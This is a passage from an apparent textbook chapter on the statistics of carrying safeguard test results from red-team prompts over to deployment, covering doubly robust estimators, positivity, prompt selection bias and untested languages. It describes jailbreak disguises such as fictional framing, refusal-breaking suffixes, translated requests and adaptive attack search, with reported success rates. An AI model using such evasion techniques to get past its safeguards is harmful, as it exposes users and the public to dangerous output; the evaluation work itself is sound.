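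Most models are somewhat wrong, and then it matters that the two errors multiply. Write m for the true harm rate given X and ŵ for the estimated weight. The estimator's error in large samples is the average, over the target population, of

(ŵ/w − 1) × (m − g).

For example, suppose the outcome model predicts 14% for plain requests instead of the correct 10%, and the estimated weights are 4 and 0.25 instead of the correct 4.75 and 0.0625. The true value is 12.5%. Outcome modelling alone gives 16.3%, weighting alone gives 20%, and the doubly robust estimate is 13.1%.

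Flexible machine learning models approach the truth slowly as data accumulate, often too slowly for valid error bars when an estimate depends on one model alone. Doubly robust estimators suit these models because the validity of their error bars depends on the product of two models' errors. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) state in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that this product must shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size. The error bars can therefore be valid even if each model's error shrinks only about as fast as one over the fourth root of the sample size. The analyst should also fit the models on one part of the data, apply them to the other, and then swap the parts, so that neither model is applied to prompts it was fitted on.

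Dahabreh and colleagues examine three versions of the estimator. One uses raw weights, one uses normalised weights, and one uses the weights to fit the outcome regression, then averages its predictions over the target. *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to several trials of the same treatments, which would let a developer pool the prompts of several red teams.

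### How the estimators compare

In the running example, all the estimators give exactly the same result because there are two kinds of prompt and plenty of each. Dahabreh and colleagues tested the estimators on less tidy data by simulating trials inside larger cohorts. They ran 36 scenarios 100,000 times each, varying trial size, cohort size, the strength of selection into the trial and the strength of effect modification. In the hardest scenarios, three covariates influenced both the outcome and participation in the trial, and one of them also modified the treatment's effect. The average effect across the whole cohort was 1.

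The following results come from the scenarios with strong selection and strong effect modification in a cohort of 2,000. Bias is the average error of the estimated effect among people outside the trial, and variance is how much the estimate changed from run to run.

| Estimator | Bias, 200 in trial | Variance, 200 in trial | Variance, 1,000 in trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result, unadjusted | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
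| Raw weights | 0.00 | 4.45 | 0.46 |
| Normalised weights | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Outcome modelling | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Doubly robust, three versions | 0.00 | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0.03 |

The unadjusted trial result was precise but badly wrong. Raw weights removed the bias, but their variance with 200 participants was 4.45, so a typical estimate missed by about 2, twice the size of the effect. Normalising the weights cut the variance to a quarter of that but introduced a small bias. Outcome modelling did best throughout, partly because every model in the simulations had the correct form, and an outcome model of the correct form can extrapolate safely. The doubly robust estimators were somewhat less precise, in exchange for protection against a wrong outcome model.

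Prompts are harder to summarise than three simple covariates. Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimators on conversations with chatbots, where the outcome was a rating of the chatbot's response. In one experiment, which resembles the red-team problem, the available ratings came mainly from conversations in which the organisers had asked users to raise controversial topics, and the target was conversations in which users chose their own topics. The researchers used a text-embedding model to turn each exchange into 15 numbers, used these and the raters' characteristics as covariates, and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

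In the first experiment, the intervals from weighting alone never contained the true value. Those from a classical doubly robust estimator contained it 82% of the time, and those from a version that learns the weights directly, instead of estimating separate probabilities and dividing them, contained it 93% of the time. In a second experiment, with conversations that safety experts had flagged as harmful, the figures were 7%, 32% and 86%. Weighting also did worse than no adjustment in the first experiment, missing by 25 points on a 100-point scale while the plain average of the available ratings missed by 1.3. The weighting formula uses raw weights, which may explain part of this. The experiments are partly artificial, since GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings in the first one, but they suggest that a developer who works from the text of prompts should not rely on weighting alone.

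### The Coronary Artery Surgery Study

Dahabreh and colleagues also applied the estimators to real data from the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which compared bypass surgery plus drugs with drugs alone for chronic coronary artery disease. The study invited eligible patients to join a randomised trial and kept records of those who declined. Among patients with complete data, 731 were in the trial and 955 were not. The researchers used seven covariates, including age, angina and the heart's pumping capacity, to carry the trial's result over to the patients who had declined.

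In the trial, 17.4% of surgery patients and 20.4% of the others died within ten years, a risk difference of −3.0 percentage points. The transported difference was −1.3 points with outcome modelling, −1.9 with either kind of weighting and −1.4 with all three doubly robust estimators. The estimated benefit of surgery was thus about half as large among those who declined, but the estimates were imprecise. The 95% interval ran from −8.7 to 2.7 in the trial and from −7.3 to about 4.7 for the doubly robust estimates, so the data are compatible with no difference between the two populations and with no benefit in either. The researchers obtained these intervals with the bootstrap, repeating the whole analysis on 10,000 new samples drawn at random from the data.

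This was an easy case for the methods. Participants and decliners had similar covariates, nobody's estimated chance of participation was near zero, and the check on the weights gave 1.001. Red-team prompts and users' prompts are unlikely to be so similar.

The agreement between the estimators shows that the choice of model made little difference. It is not evidence for exchangeability over S, because all the estimators assume it. If plain requests did more harm in deployment than in the test, as in the earlier example where the true figure was 6.25%, all the estimators would still return 2.45%. Double robustness protects against errors in describing the data, but no estimator corrects for a failed condition. A larger test would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Kaur similarly argues that statistical power cannot make up for prompts that do not represent deployment.

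### When doubly robust estimators do worse

An estimate that combines two slightly wrong models can be worse than an estimate from one of them. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) simulated a population with an average outcome of 210, in which about half the outcomes were missing. The observed outcomes averaged 200. Each estimator used distorted versions of the covariates, so both the outcome model and the model of missingness were wrong. Standard checks did not detect the errors, and the wrong models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models.

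With 1,000 units per sample, ordinary regression had a root-mean-square error of 1.72. The standard doubly robust estimator had an error of 157.21, far worse than the error of 10 from making no adjustment. Its error was 12.96 with 200 units, so more data made it worse. This happened because a handful of units had an estimated chance of being observed that was almost zero. Each received a very large weight, which the correction multiplied by the outcome model's error for that unit. Rare, extreme errors account for most of the 157.21, but the median error was also larger, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for regression.

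Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Performance of Double-Robust Estimators When "Inverse Probability" Weights Are Highly Variable*, replied that Kang and Schafer's example happened to suit regression. When they hid the visible outcomes and revealed the missing ones, every doubly robust estimator that Kang and Schafer had tried beat regression. In one run, they found a unit whose estimated chance of being observed was below 1 in 17,000. If the outcome had been a yes-or-no variable like harm, raw weighting could have given a "probability" above 17.

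Kang and Schafer and Robins and colleagues agree on more than their exchange suggests. Robins and colleagues write that when a few weights dominate, no estimator is guaranteed to perform well, and one usually cannot tell from the data which to trust. They advise either giving no estimate or varying both models and reporting how much the estimates differ. They also favour doubly robust estimators whose estimates always stay within the outcome's possible range. Kang and Schafer found that normalising the weights helped in their example too.

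Landesberg and Narayan met a milder form of the problem with language models. They had expected the doubly robust estimator to win, but it ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for outcome modelling. They attribute this tiny gap to the weighting, which added noise because the logged responses overlapped so little with the ones they wanted to predict. A developer whose red-team test has very few ordinary requests should therefore compare the doubly robust estimate with plain outcome modelling. If the two differ greatly, the result depends on a few heavily weighted prompts, and the developer will probably learn more from reading those prompts one by one than from a better formula.

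### Prompts written from shared templates

All these calculations assume that the test prompts are independent draws, but they often aren't, because testers reuse what works. One disguise, such as a request to write a scene for a novel, can yield dozens of prompts that differ only in the forbidden topic, and a safeguard that catches one will probably catch most of the others. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured repetition in AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests often used in safety tests. At a strict similarity threshold, more than 45% of the entries were near-identical to others. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems.

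Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluations:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1).

Here n̄ is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of prompts from the same template. Suppose the 200 plain requests in the running example came from 20 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 5.5, so the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Because plain requests have 95% of the weight, the standard error of the deployment estimate grows by a factor of about 2.3. The same repetition among the 800 disguised requests would barely change the standard error, because they have little weight.

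The correction can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times the naive figure, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. His formula sums the products of the errors for every pair of questions in the same group, so a developer doesn't need to know ρ in advance.

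Running the same prompt many times does not help with this either, because repeated runs average out the model's randomness but give no information about prompts that nobody wrote. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second run of each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Running each prompt in both arms does help, because the developer can take the difference between the arms prompt by prompt, which cancels much of the variation in prompt difficulty. If the scores in the two arms have equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness left in them, the variance of the estimated effect is half what it would be with separate prompts in each arm.

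For a transported effect, the developer should therefore weight these differences and group them by template. If it uses the bootstrap, it should draw whole templates, not single prompts. With few templates, the resulting error bars still tend to be too narrow. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and the example has only 20. Thirty new templates with one prompt each would improve the estimate more than ten more variants of each existing one.

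## Can exchangeability be defended when developers choose the prompts?

The best case for exchangeability takes X to be the complete input, including any tools that the model can use, because a model's reply depends only on that input and on chance. Let p_a(x) be the probability that input x leads to harmful output in arm a. If the developer deploys the same system that it tested, then for every input x

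E[Y^a | X = x, S = 1] = p_a(x) = E[Y^a | X = x, S = 0].

Exchangeability over S then holds exactly. Medicine has nothing so convenient, because two patients with identical records can still respond differently to a drug.

The argument holds even if developers choose prompts based on their results. Suppose a red-teamer keeps a prompt because it worked yesterday. If its chance of working is 60%, the chance is still 60% on a fresh run today, and it is the same for a user who types the same words. The developer only has to discard yesterday's result, because the prompt was kept on the condition that it succeeded.

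But X has to contain everything that reaches the system, which in current products includes more than the conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and another safeguard combines safety signals from several conversations. The same words can therefore get an answer in one account and a refusal in another, so X must include the account's status and history. A tester using a new account does not test this part of the protection.

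Reproducing the full input is also difficult. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took de-identified conversations from the traffic of an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and regenerated the last reply. Even when GPT-5.4 Thinking itself wrote the new reply, the rates of disallowed content differed from those in production. OpenAI names difficulty reconstructing the original contexts as one source of error, along with changes over time in the traffic and in its own processing.

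The argument also covers only outcomes that the output determines. So far Y has been a judge's verdict on the output. If Y were instead the harm that somebody later does with the output, two people could send identical inputs and have very different outcomes, because one has the equipment and intention to cause harm and the other is writing a novel. Testers never act on the answers they get, so by this measure the harm in the test is zero in both arms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming because exercises end once harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare what people could do with the model's help to what they could do with ordinary tools such as web search. To carry over an effect on later harm, a developer would need information about users that isn't in their prompts.

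### The cost in positivity

The drawback of this defence is that positivity fails, because exact inputs almost never recur. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 224 Korean adversarial prompts, 78% of them multi-turn conversations, with a median of six messages and a maximum of 78. No user is likely to repeat the longest of these conversations exactly.

In practice, the developer replaces the input with a description of it, such as its topic, the type of attack, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). Every estimator then relies on prompts with the same or similar descriptions having the same average harm rate, which the argument from the whole input no longer guarantees. Even an embedding, the most detailed of these descriptions, can miss differences that affect the model's reply. For example, a short suffix designed to break down a model's refusals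 may barely change a request's embedding.

Recording hundreds of features to approximate the whole input tends to fail, and D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show why in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They study treated and untreated units in observational data, but their results apply to any two groups, including test and target prompts. Strict overlap, a stronger form of positivity, requires that a unit's probability of belonging to one group, given X, always lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. As the number of covariates grows, strict overlap forces the average gap between the two groups' covariate means towards zero, unless the covariates are strongly correlated.

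Many small differences between test prompts and users' prompts can together make a prompt's source easy to guess. Suppose a punctuation habit occurs in 55% of test prompts and 45% of users' prompts. Someone guessing a prompt's source from this habit alone would be right 55% of the time. With 500 independent features that each differ this much, the best guess would be right about 99% of the time.

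D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, no classifier can tell test prompts from target prompts with accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, then η is at most 0.01. A developer who wants to estimate the effect in deployment needs only half of the condition, because test prompts unlike any user's can get weights near zero. But if the classifier's data contain equal numbers of test and target prompts, 99% accuracy implies that some users' prompts need weights of 50 or more. In the running example, where X records only whether a request is plain or disguised, the best classifier is right 87.5% of the time and the largest weight is 4.75.

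Dropping the prompts without counterparts is a limited remedy because it can discard most of the data. Suppose the developer keeps only prompts whose probability of coming from the test, given X, lies between 10% and 90%. By another result in the paper, this rule keeps at most 10% of the pooled prompts if a classifier can distinguish test prompts from user prompts with 99% accuracy. The estimate would then describe only the few users who write like red-teamers.

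D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for a summary of X that leaves out whatever reveals a unit's group but does not affect its outcome. One candidate is a prognostic score, which keeps all the information X has about the potential outcomes. The score would leave out punctuation, and positivity would have to hold only for the score. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) takes a similar approach to estimating the effect of an attribute of a text. Its method first learns a representation of the text that keeps the information needed to adjust for confounding and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap.

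A developer could likewise train a model to predict harm in each arm and use its internal summary of a prompt as X. This is probably the best available compromise, but the model can learn only from differences among the test prompts. If the safeguard detects every disguise used in the test prompts, the model cannot learn that the type of disguise matters.

### Two hidden kinds of disguised request

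The running example shows the error a coarse X can cause. Suppose disguised requests come in two kinds, *evasive* and *detectable*, which the developer has not recorded separately. Without the safeguard, both produce harmful output 60% of the time. With it, detectable requests never do, but the safeguard misses evasive requests, so their rate stays at 60%. Evasive requests make up half of the disguised prompts in the test but only a tenth of those in deployment.

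The earlier figures still hold. In the test, 400 evasive and 400 detectable prompts give 240 harmful outputs with the safeguard on, the 30% that the developer observed. Reweighting applies this 30% to the 5% of deployment requests that are disguised and predicts 2.45% harm overall. The true rate among disguised requests in deployment is 0.1 × 60% = 6%, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%, and the safeguard prevents 90% of the harm rather than the predicted 80%.

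The prediction depends on which disguised requests the red team happened to collect:

| Disguised prompts in the test | Their harm rate with safeguard on | Predicted harm in deployment | Predicted relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evasive | 60% | 3.95% | 68% |
| Half evasive | 30% | 2.45% | 80% |
| One tenth evasive, as in deployment | 6% | 1.25% | 90% |
| All detectable | 0% | 0.95% | 92% |

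The developer could not detect this problem from the arm without the safeguard, because the predicted harm there is 12.5% in every row. If it ran each disguised test prompt ten times with the safeguard on, half of the prompts would succeed about six times and the other half never. This would show the developer that "disguised" was too coarse a description, but not how many of its users' disguised requests were evasive.

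Real tests also contain hidden kinds of prompt. On OpenAI's benchmark of difficult prompts about hate, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable replies 86.8% of the time, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated, apparently only because the score was surprising, and found that the score was due to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which did not violate its policies. The category included both these translation requests and requests to write hateful text.

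Whether the hidden kinds occur in different proportions in the test and in deployment depends on how the developer chose the prompts. Choosing them by recorded features does no harm, because X accounts for those features, but choosing them by outcome can make the proportions differ. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) includes a theorem that an analyst who sees only selected units can recover the distribution of an outcome given X if and only if outcome and selection are independent given X. Otherwise the analyst has to assume something about the form of the relationship. If X is the whole input, outcomes on fresh runs are independent of selection given X, even if the tester chose prompts by their earlier results. If X is coarse, they generally aren't, because a prompt's earlier success reveals something about it that X leaves out.

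### Prompts written from a policy

The simplest way to build a test is to take the developer's usage policy and write prompts for each kind of harm it forbids. The 224 prompts for A.X K2 cover five domains of harm and came from the developer's annotators and an in-house red-teaming event. If writers do not try their prompts out first, selection depends on the category of harm, which the developer records, and on the writers' habits, which are mostly unrecorded. The outcome affects selection only indirectly, through the writers' ideas about what might work. Conversations are a partial exception, because a tester who writes a third message after reading a model's reply to the second has let an outcome shape the prompt.

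Prompt writers' habits can bias the measured effect in either direction. People who work from a policy tend to use its wording. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from written rules. A safeguard of that type will probably do better on prompts that follow the same rules than on users' own phrasing, so the test would overstate the protection.

Badly chosen prompts can also make a safeguard look less effective than it is. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined include a harmless question about adult dating apps as well as the ones about politics. Some of the set's categories, including adult content, had reported success rates of 80% to 94% without any jailbreak. A good safeguard lets such harmless questions through, so the judge still counts the answers as harm. Suppose a fifth of the plain prompts in the running example were harmless questions that the model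 always answers and the judge always marks as harmful. The measured harm rate for plain prompts would be 28% without the safeguard and 20.8% with it, a reduction of 26% instead of 90%.

### Prompts that beat the unguarded model

Many testers try a candidate prompt on the model without the safeguard and keep it only if it works. Here selection depends directly on the outcome in the arm without the safeguard. If testers keep a prompt that succeeds with probability p after a single successful run, the average success probability among the kept prompts is

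E[p²] / E[p],

which is larger than E[p] unless every prompt has the same p. Say half of all disguised requests succeed 90% of the time and half 30%. Their average is 60%, but among the prompts that testers keep it is 75%, even on fresh runs.

The effect of this selection on the estimate depends on which prompts the safeguard stops. If the safeguard halves the harm from every prompt, the test shows a reduction of 37.5 points instead of the true 30, but the relative reduction is correct at 50%. But a safeguard may stop the crude requests that the model already tends to refuse. Suppose it stops all the requests that succeed 30% of the time and none that succeed 90% of the time. The true reduction is then 15 points, or 25%, while the test shows 7.5 points, or 10%. So I would not assume that this kind of selection makes a safeguard look good just because it leaves more harm to prevent.

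Unsafe replies can appear far more common on selected prompts than in ordinary traffic. On OpenAI's benchmark of harassment cases that earlier models handled badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies were unsafe without the company's other safeguards. On conversations representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would violate the harassment policy. The first figure is some 300 times the second, but this ratio reflects the choice of topic as well as the choice of hard cases, because the benchmark contains only conversations that bear on harassment and most turns in ordinary traffic have nothing to do with it.

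### Prompts that beat an earlier safeguard

A red team that has worked on several versions of a safeguard usually has a file of prompts that got past the previous one. Selecting prompts from this file makes selection depend on an outcome in the arm with the safeguard, though for an older version. If the new version has some of the same blind spots, the file contains too many evasive requests and the test understates the protection. This could produce the numbers in the running example. Evasive requests would rise from a tenth of disguised prompts to half if the red team were nine times as likely to keep an evasive request as a detectable one, which is not an extreme ratio for people whose job is to find what gets through.

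The bias is worse when a developer uses such a file to compare the old safeguard with the new one. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports experiments with 18 pretrained language models on test items filtered to be hard for one model. The filtering disproportionately lowered the scores of models built on the same pretrained model as the one used for filtering, and the models' ranking depended on which model was used. A new safeguard that differs from its predecessor can therefore look better on the predecessor's failures without being better on average.

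OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts for Astra came from attacker models told to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that those earlier models' lower refusal rates are therefore expected. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts were produced the same way, some of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose them.

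### Prompts from the safeguard's training data

Once a red team has found prompts that get past a safeguard, developers usually train the next version on them. Rerunning those prompts is a sensible way to check that the repair worked, but it no longer measures protection against anyone else's prompts. The bias also reverses, because the prompt set that had too many evasive requests before training now has too many detectable ones. In the running example, a test whose disguised prompts all came from the training data would predict 0.95% harm instead of the true 1.25%. The error is small only because plain requests have 95% of the weight and the example leaves their harm rate unchanged. If the plain prompts also came from the training data, and the safeguard had learned to stop them all, the test would predict zero harm.

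The developer can record whether a prompt was in the training data, unlike a hidden blind spot. But adding this to X does not help if every test prompt was in the training data and hardly any user's prompt was, because positivity then fails. The test has to include prompts from outside the training data. OpenAI used an attacker model that had produced none of the training data for half of the prompts in each of Astra's fixed jailbreak evaluations. Comparing refusal rates between the two halves would show whether familiarity matters. Similar rates would be reassuring about new prompts from automated attackers, but rather less so about prompts from people.

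### Prompts found by adaptive search

An adaptive attacker tries a prompt, reads the reply, changes the prompt and tries again, so selection depends at every step on the outcomes of the system under test. In the running example, an attacker searching against the safeguarded system would soon abandon detectable disguises, which never work. If the final disguised prompts were all evasive, reweighting would predict 3.95% harm, more than three times the true figure.

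The number of attempts shifts the result in the same direction. Suppose a prompt succeeds 60% of the time without the safeguard and 6% with it, so the safeguard prevents 90% of the harm from a single attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, the attacker succeeds at least once almost every time without the safeguard and 71% of the time with it, so the reduction falls to 29%. For Astra, OpenAI reports a worst-case rate of this type, where the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attempts. That is the right measure for determined attackers, but it understates how well a safeguard works against users who give up after one refusal. Real success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than this calculation suggests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of the textbook on AI evaluation, explains that many prompts have almost no chance of success on any attempt,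 so the average over prompts rises more slowly than the rate for a typical prompt.

Adaptive selection can sometimes be corrected. Stanford AIMS Lab discusses adaptive tests that pick each question from a fixed bank according to the answers so far. If the algorithm picks at random with known probabilities, the analyst can weight the answers to undo the selection. This doesn't work if the algorithm always picks the most informative question, because the others then have no chance of being selected. Red-team searches mostly write new prompts instead of drawing from a bank, so nobody knows how likely a given prompt was to come up.

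### What a developer would have to record and show

To defend exchangeability, a developer should start with a record of how each prompt entered the test. The record would show who wrote the prompt, what instructions they had, which systems it was tried on and what the results were. It would also cover the prompts the red team discarded, because without them nobody can tell how strongly a prompt's success influenced its selection. The estimate should use outcomes from fresh runs that played no part in the selection.

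The history of the test prompts is useful even though users' prompts have no comparable history. In *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results*, Egami and Hartman (2019) studied a programme of cash grants for young adults in Northern Uganda, with more than 40 covariates for the participants but only eight for the wider population. An analyst can satisfy exchangeability by adjusting for everything that drove selection or everything that modifies the effect, but Egami and Hartman show that a smaller set may be enough and that data from the experiment can identify it. To do this, the analyst needs data on the variables that drove selection only for the participants. If outcomes within each arm no longer depend on those variables once X is known, X is sufficient for exchangeability.

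In the running example, suppose the records show that the 400 evasive prompts came from a file of prompts that had got past an earlier safeguard. With the new safeguard on, 240 of these 400 produce harmful output, and none of the other 400 disguised prompts does. Among prompts with the same X, outcomes still depend on the source, so adjusting for whether a prompt is disguised is not enough. The developer has to find a feature that explains the difference and that it can measure in its logs.

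The best objection is that the check assumes a complete record. Testers act on hunches they never write down, and a tester who knows the safeguard well selects for evasive prompts while composing them, before there is any result to record. The check also cannot work if every disguised prompt came from the same file, because there is nothing to compare. And passing it is weak evidence when harm is rare. Plain requests have 95% of the weight, but the 200 plain prompts produced only two harmful outputs with the safeguard on, too few to show whether the harm rate depends on who wrote them.

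A common type of safeguard is a classifier that reads only the user's input and gives each prompt a score. The developer can compute this score for logged requests without generating any harmful output, and it is more useful than a description of the prompt. The score is a property of the prompt and is the same in both arms, so it can be part of X. In the running example, the scores would show that the classifier stops half of the disguised prompts in the test but 90% of those in deployment. Reweighting by the classifier's decision as well as the disguise would give the correct 1.25%. This seems to me the strongest practical defence, but it covers only what the classifier stops.

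The model may still answer testers' and users' requests at different rates, even among requests the safeguard lets through. A safeguard that consists of training the model to refuse has no separate score, and a classifier that reads outputs can't give a score until the model has responded.

The developer also has to measure X in the same way in the test and in the logs. Red-teamers can say which of their prompts are disguised, but a person or a model has to label users' prompts, and a disguise good enough to fool the safeguard may also fool the labeller. Suppose the labeller recognises only half of the disguised requests in the logs and counts the rest as plain. The developer would then estimate that disguised requests make up 2.5% of the target instead of 5%, and would expect them to add 0.025 × 60% = 1.5 points of harm without the safeguard instead of the true 3 points.

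Having people label a sample of test prompts without knowing which ones the red team disguised would show how often this happens, at least for the red team's disguises.

Developers also need to show overlap, by reporting the largest weights and the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate test prompts from logged ones. They can always improve these figures by describing prompts more coarsely. If harm category is the only covariate, for example, overlap may look excellent even though the same category includes both evasive and detectable requests. The figures are therefore useful only if they are computed with the same X that passed the check on selection history.

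Careful planning does not remove the problem, and setting targets for difficulty, a standard piece of advice, can make it worse. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends that red teams work from a written specification with a taxonomy of attacks, a minimum number of prompts for each category, difficulty targets and a scoring rubric. The taxonomy and minimum numbers help because they tie selection to recorded features. Hard prompts are good for ranking strong systems, but red teams learn how hard a prompt is from how often it succeeds, so filling a quota of hard prompts means selecting on the outcome.

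*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that institutions set out such arguments in a "Validity Case", which states a claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, the uses it permits and what should happen if the justification fails. For a safeguard, the claim would have to name the outcome, the target population and X. A developer could make a reasonable case for an input classifier tested on prompts that nobody had screened for success, if X included the classifier's score. The developer could not make a good case for a pool that mixes old jailbreaks, training prompts and the results of adaptive search, with only the topic on record. The biases differ in direction, so without the selection history the developer cannot tell whether the transported effect is too high or too low.

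## What does a test show about kinds of prompt it never tried?

The test in the running example included evasive requests, but in the wrong proportion. A test may also entirely omit a kind of prompt that users send, such as requests in Thai. The developer then has no outcomes for that kind to reweight, however well it describes the prompts.

### Excluded by design or missing by chance

A test that excludes Thai by design, for instance by admitting only English, will contain no Thai however large it grows. A test can also miss Thai by chance. If 0.1% of logged requests are in Thai and the developer draws 500 at random, there is a 61% chance that none are in Thai. With 5,000 draws, the chance falls below 1%. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call an exclusion by design a deterministic failure of positivity and an absence by chance a stochastic one. More data collected the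 same way can fix a stochastic failure but not a deterministic one.

The data alone cannot show whether a kind of prompt is missing by chance or because the test could never have included it. Zivich and colleagues give a table in which all 15 patients of one type received the treatment. Such patients may always receive it, or 1% of them may go untreated and none of those were in the sample. A developer can usually tell which is true because it wrote the test's rules, but prompts can also be missing for reasons the rules don't mention. If nobody on the red team speaks Thai, there is almost no chance of a Thai prompt even though no rule forbids one.

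*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only known risks that their designers had defined in advance, and only 34% state which risks they leave out.

### A clean test and a harmful deployment

Kaur shows that a test in which no prompt produces harmful output puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless some assumption links the test's prompts to users' prompts. Suppose test prompts come from a distribution Q and deployment prompts from a distribution P, and the system fails on every prompt of one kind, A, and on no others. The harm rate is then Q(A) in the test and P(A) in deployment, and Q(A) can be close to zero while P(A) is close to one.

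Suppose, as an invented example, that harm results from every request in Thai and from no others, and that Thai requests make up 0.1% of the prompts that testers might write and 90% of those that users send. A test of 520 prompts then has a 59% chance of containing no Thai and therefore finding no harm, even though 90% of requests in deployment produce it.

A developer who records language would notice this quickly, since the logs would be full of Thai. The danger is greater when the missing kind of prompt depends on something nobody records. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, illustrates this with the cash-grant programme in Northern Uganda that Egami and Hartman also studied. Everyone in the experiment had completed a grant application and passed a screening, so the experiment included nobody without the motivation to apply. Measuring motivation in the wider population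 would reveal that unmotivated people were missing, but the experiment would still have no outcomes for them.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model received 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of its English replies were unsafe, but 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages were (9.3%). With no unsafe replies in 75, the true English rate could still be as high as 3.9% (at 95% confidence), but the rate in the other languages was more than twice that. The 9.3% is uncertain because another model labelled the replies and Gaikwad does not separate real failures from errors in translation and labelling. Still, a developer who had tested only in English would have had no reason to look for a higher rate in other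 languages.

Manufacturers of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, made the same mistake. Gaikwad recalls that they calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people. The devices had been in clinical use for decades when researchers reported that they read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

### Benchmark prompts and ordinary traffic

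Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar list of 400 harmful requests, with 9,089 real first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The average similarity within the benchmarks was 0.18 when measured by the prompts' words and 0.19 when measured by their embeddings, but between the benchmarks and the real messages it was only about 0.06 on both measures.

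Using both benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. By two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the real messages. Kaur concludes that both sample from a narrow region of adversarial prompts.

These figures describe ordinary traffic, as Kaur points out. Deployment also includes misuse and deliberate attacks, and a benchmark could be far from ordinary questions but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. If the target population is harmful requests, as in the running example, the benchmark should be compared with those, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. Low average similarity is also weak evidence against positivity. A benchmark about weapons will score low against a log full of recipes and homework even if the benchmark contains every kind of weapons request in the log.

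### Narrowing the target population

In *Transportability without positivity* (2023), Zivich, Edwards and colleagues tried several remedies on the example of a clinic choosing between two text messages, one offering patients home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and the other inviting them to a walk-in test. They took a real trial of the two messages, removed all the women from the data, and used the remaining 1,016 men to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. They could then check the predictions against the full trial.

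One remedy is to narrow the target population to men. This gives a valid answer to a different question, but the clinic still has to decide what to send its female patients. As Zivich and colleagues put it, "avoidance of a decision is still a decision". Another remedy is to leave gender out of the covariates and let men stand in for women. When Zivich and colleagues applied either result to the whole clinic, they overstated the benefit of the kits, because the kits worked better for men.

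A developer can likewise limit its claim to requests in English. Under the tutorial by Dahabreh and colleagues, it has to do so if the test's entry rules involve features that exchangeability requires. The narrower claim is honest, but it gives no guidance about Thai users unless the developer also withholds the system from them. Huang separates the error from ignoring the missing group into the group's share of the target and how much its effect differs. In the simplest form,

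error = share of target left out × (effect in the tested group − effect in the missing group).

If 3% of deployment prompts are in an untested language and the safeguard does nothing in that language, applying the tested effect of 10.05 points to everyone overstates the average effect by only 0.3 points. The average doesn't show that people who write in that language get no protection from the safeguard.

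Some methods keep more of the original target. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) describes weights that change the target's mix on some covariates and leave the others as they are. A developer could use them to preserve the mix of topics, for example, while accepting a smaller share of long prompts than users send. Whatever the method, the developer should describe in words whom the narrowed target leaves out. *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* (Liu, McGrath and Hou, 2026) uses decision trees to find such groups in trials that follow patients over time.

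### Extrapolating with a model

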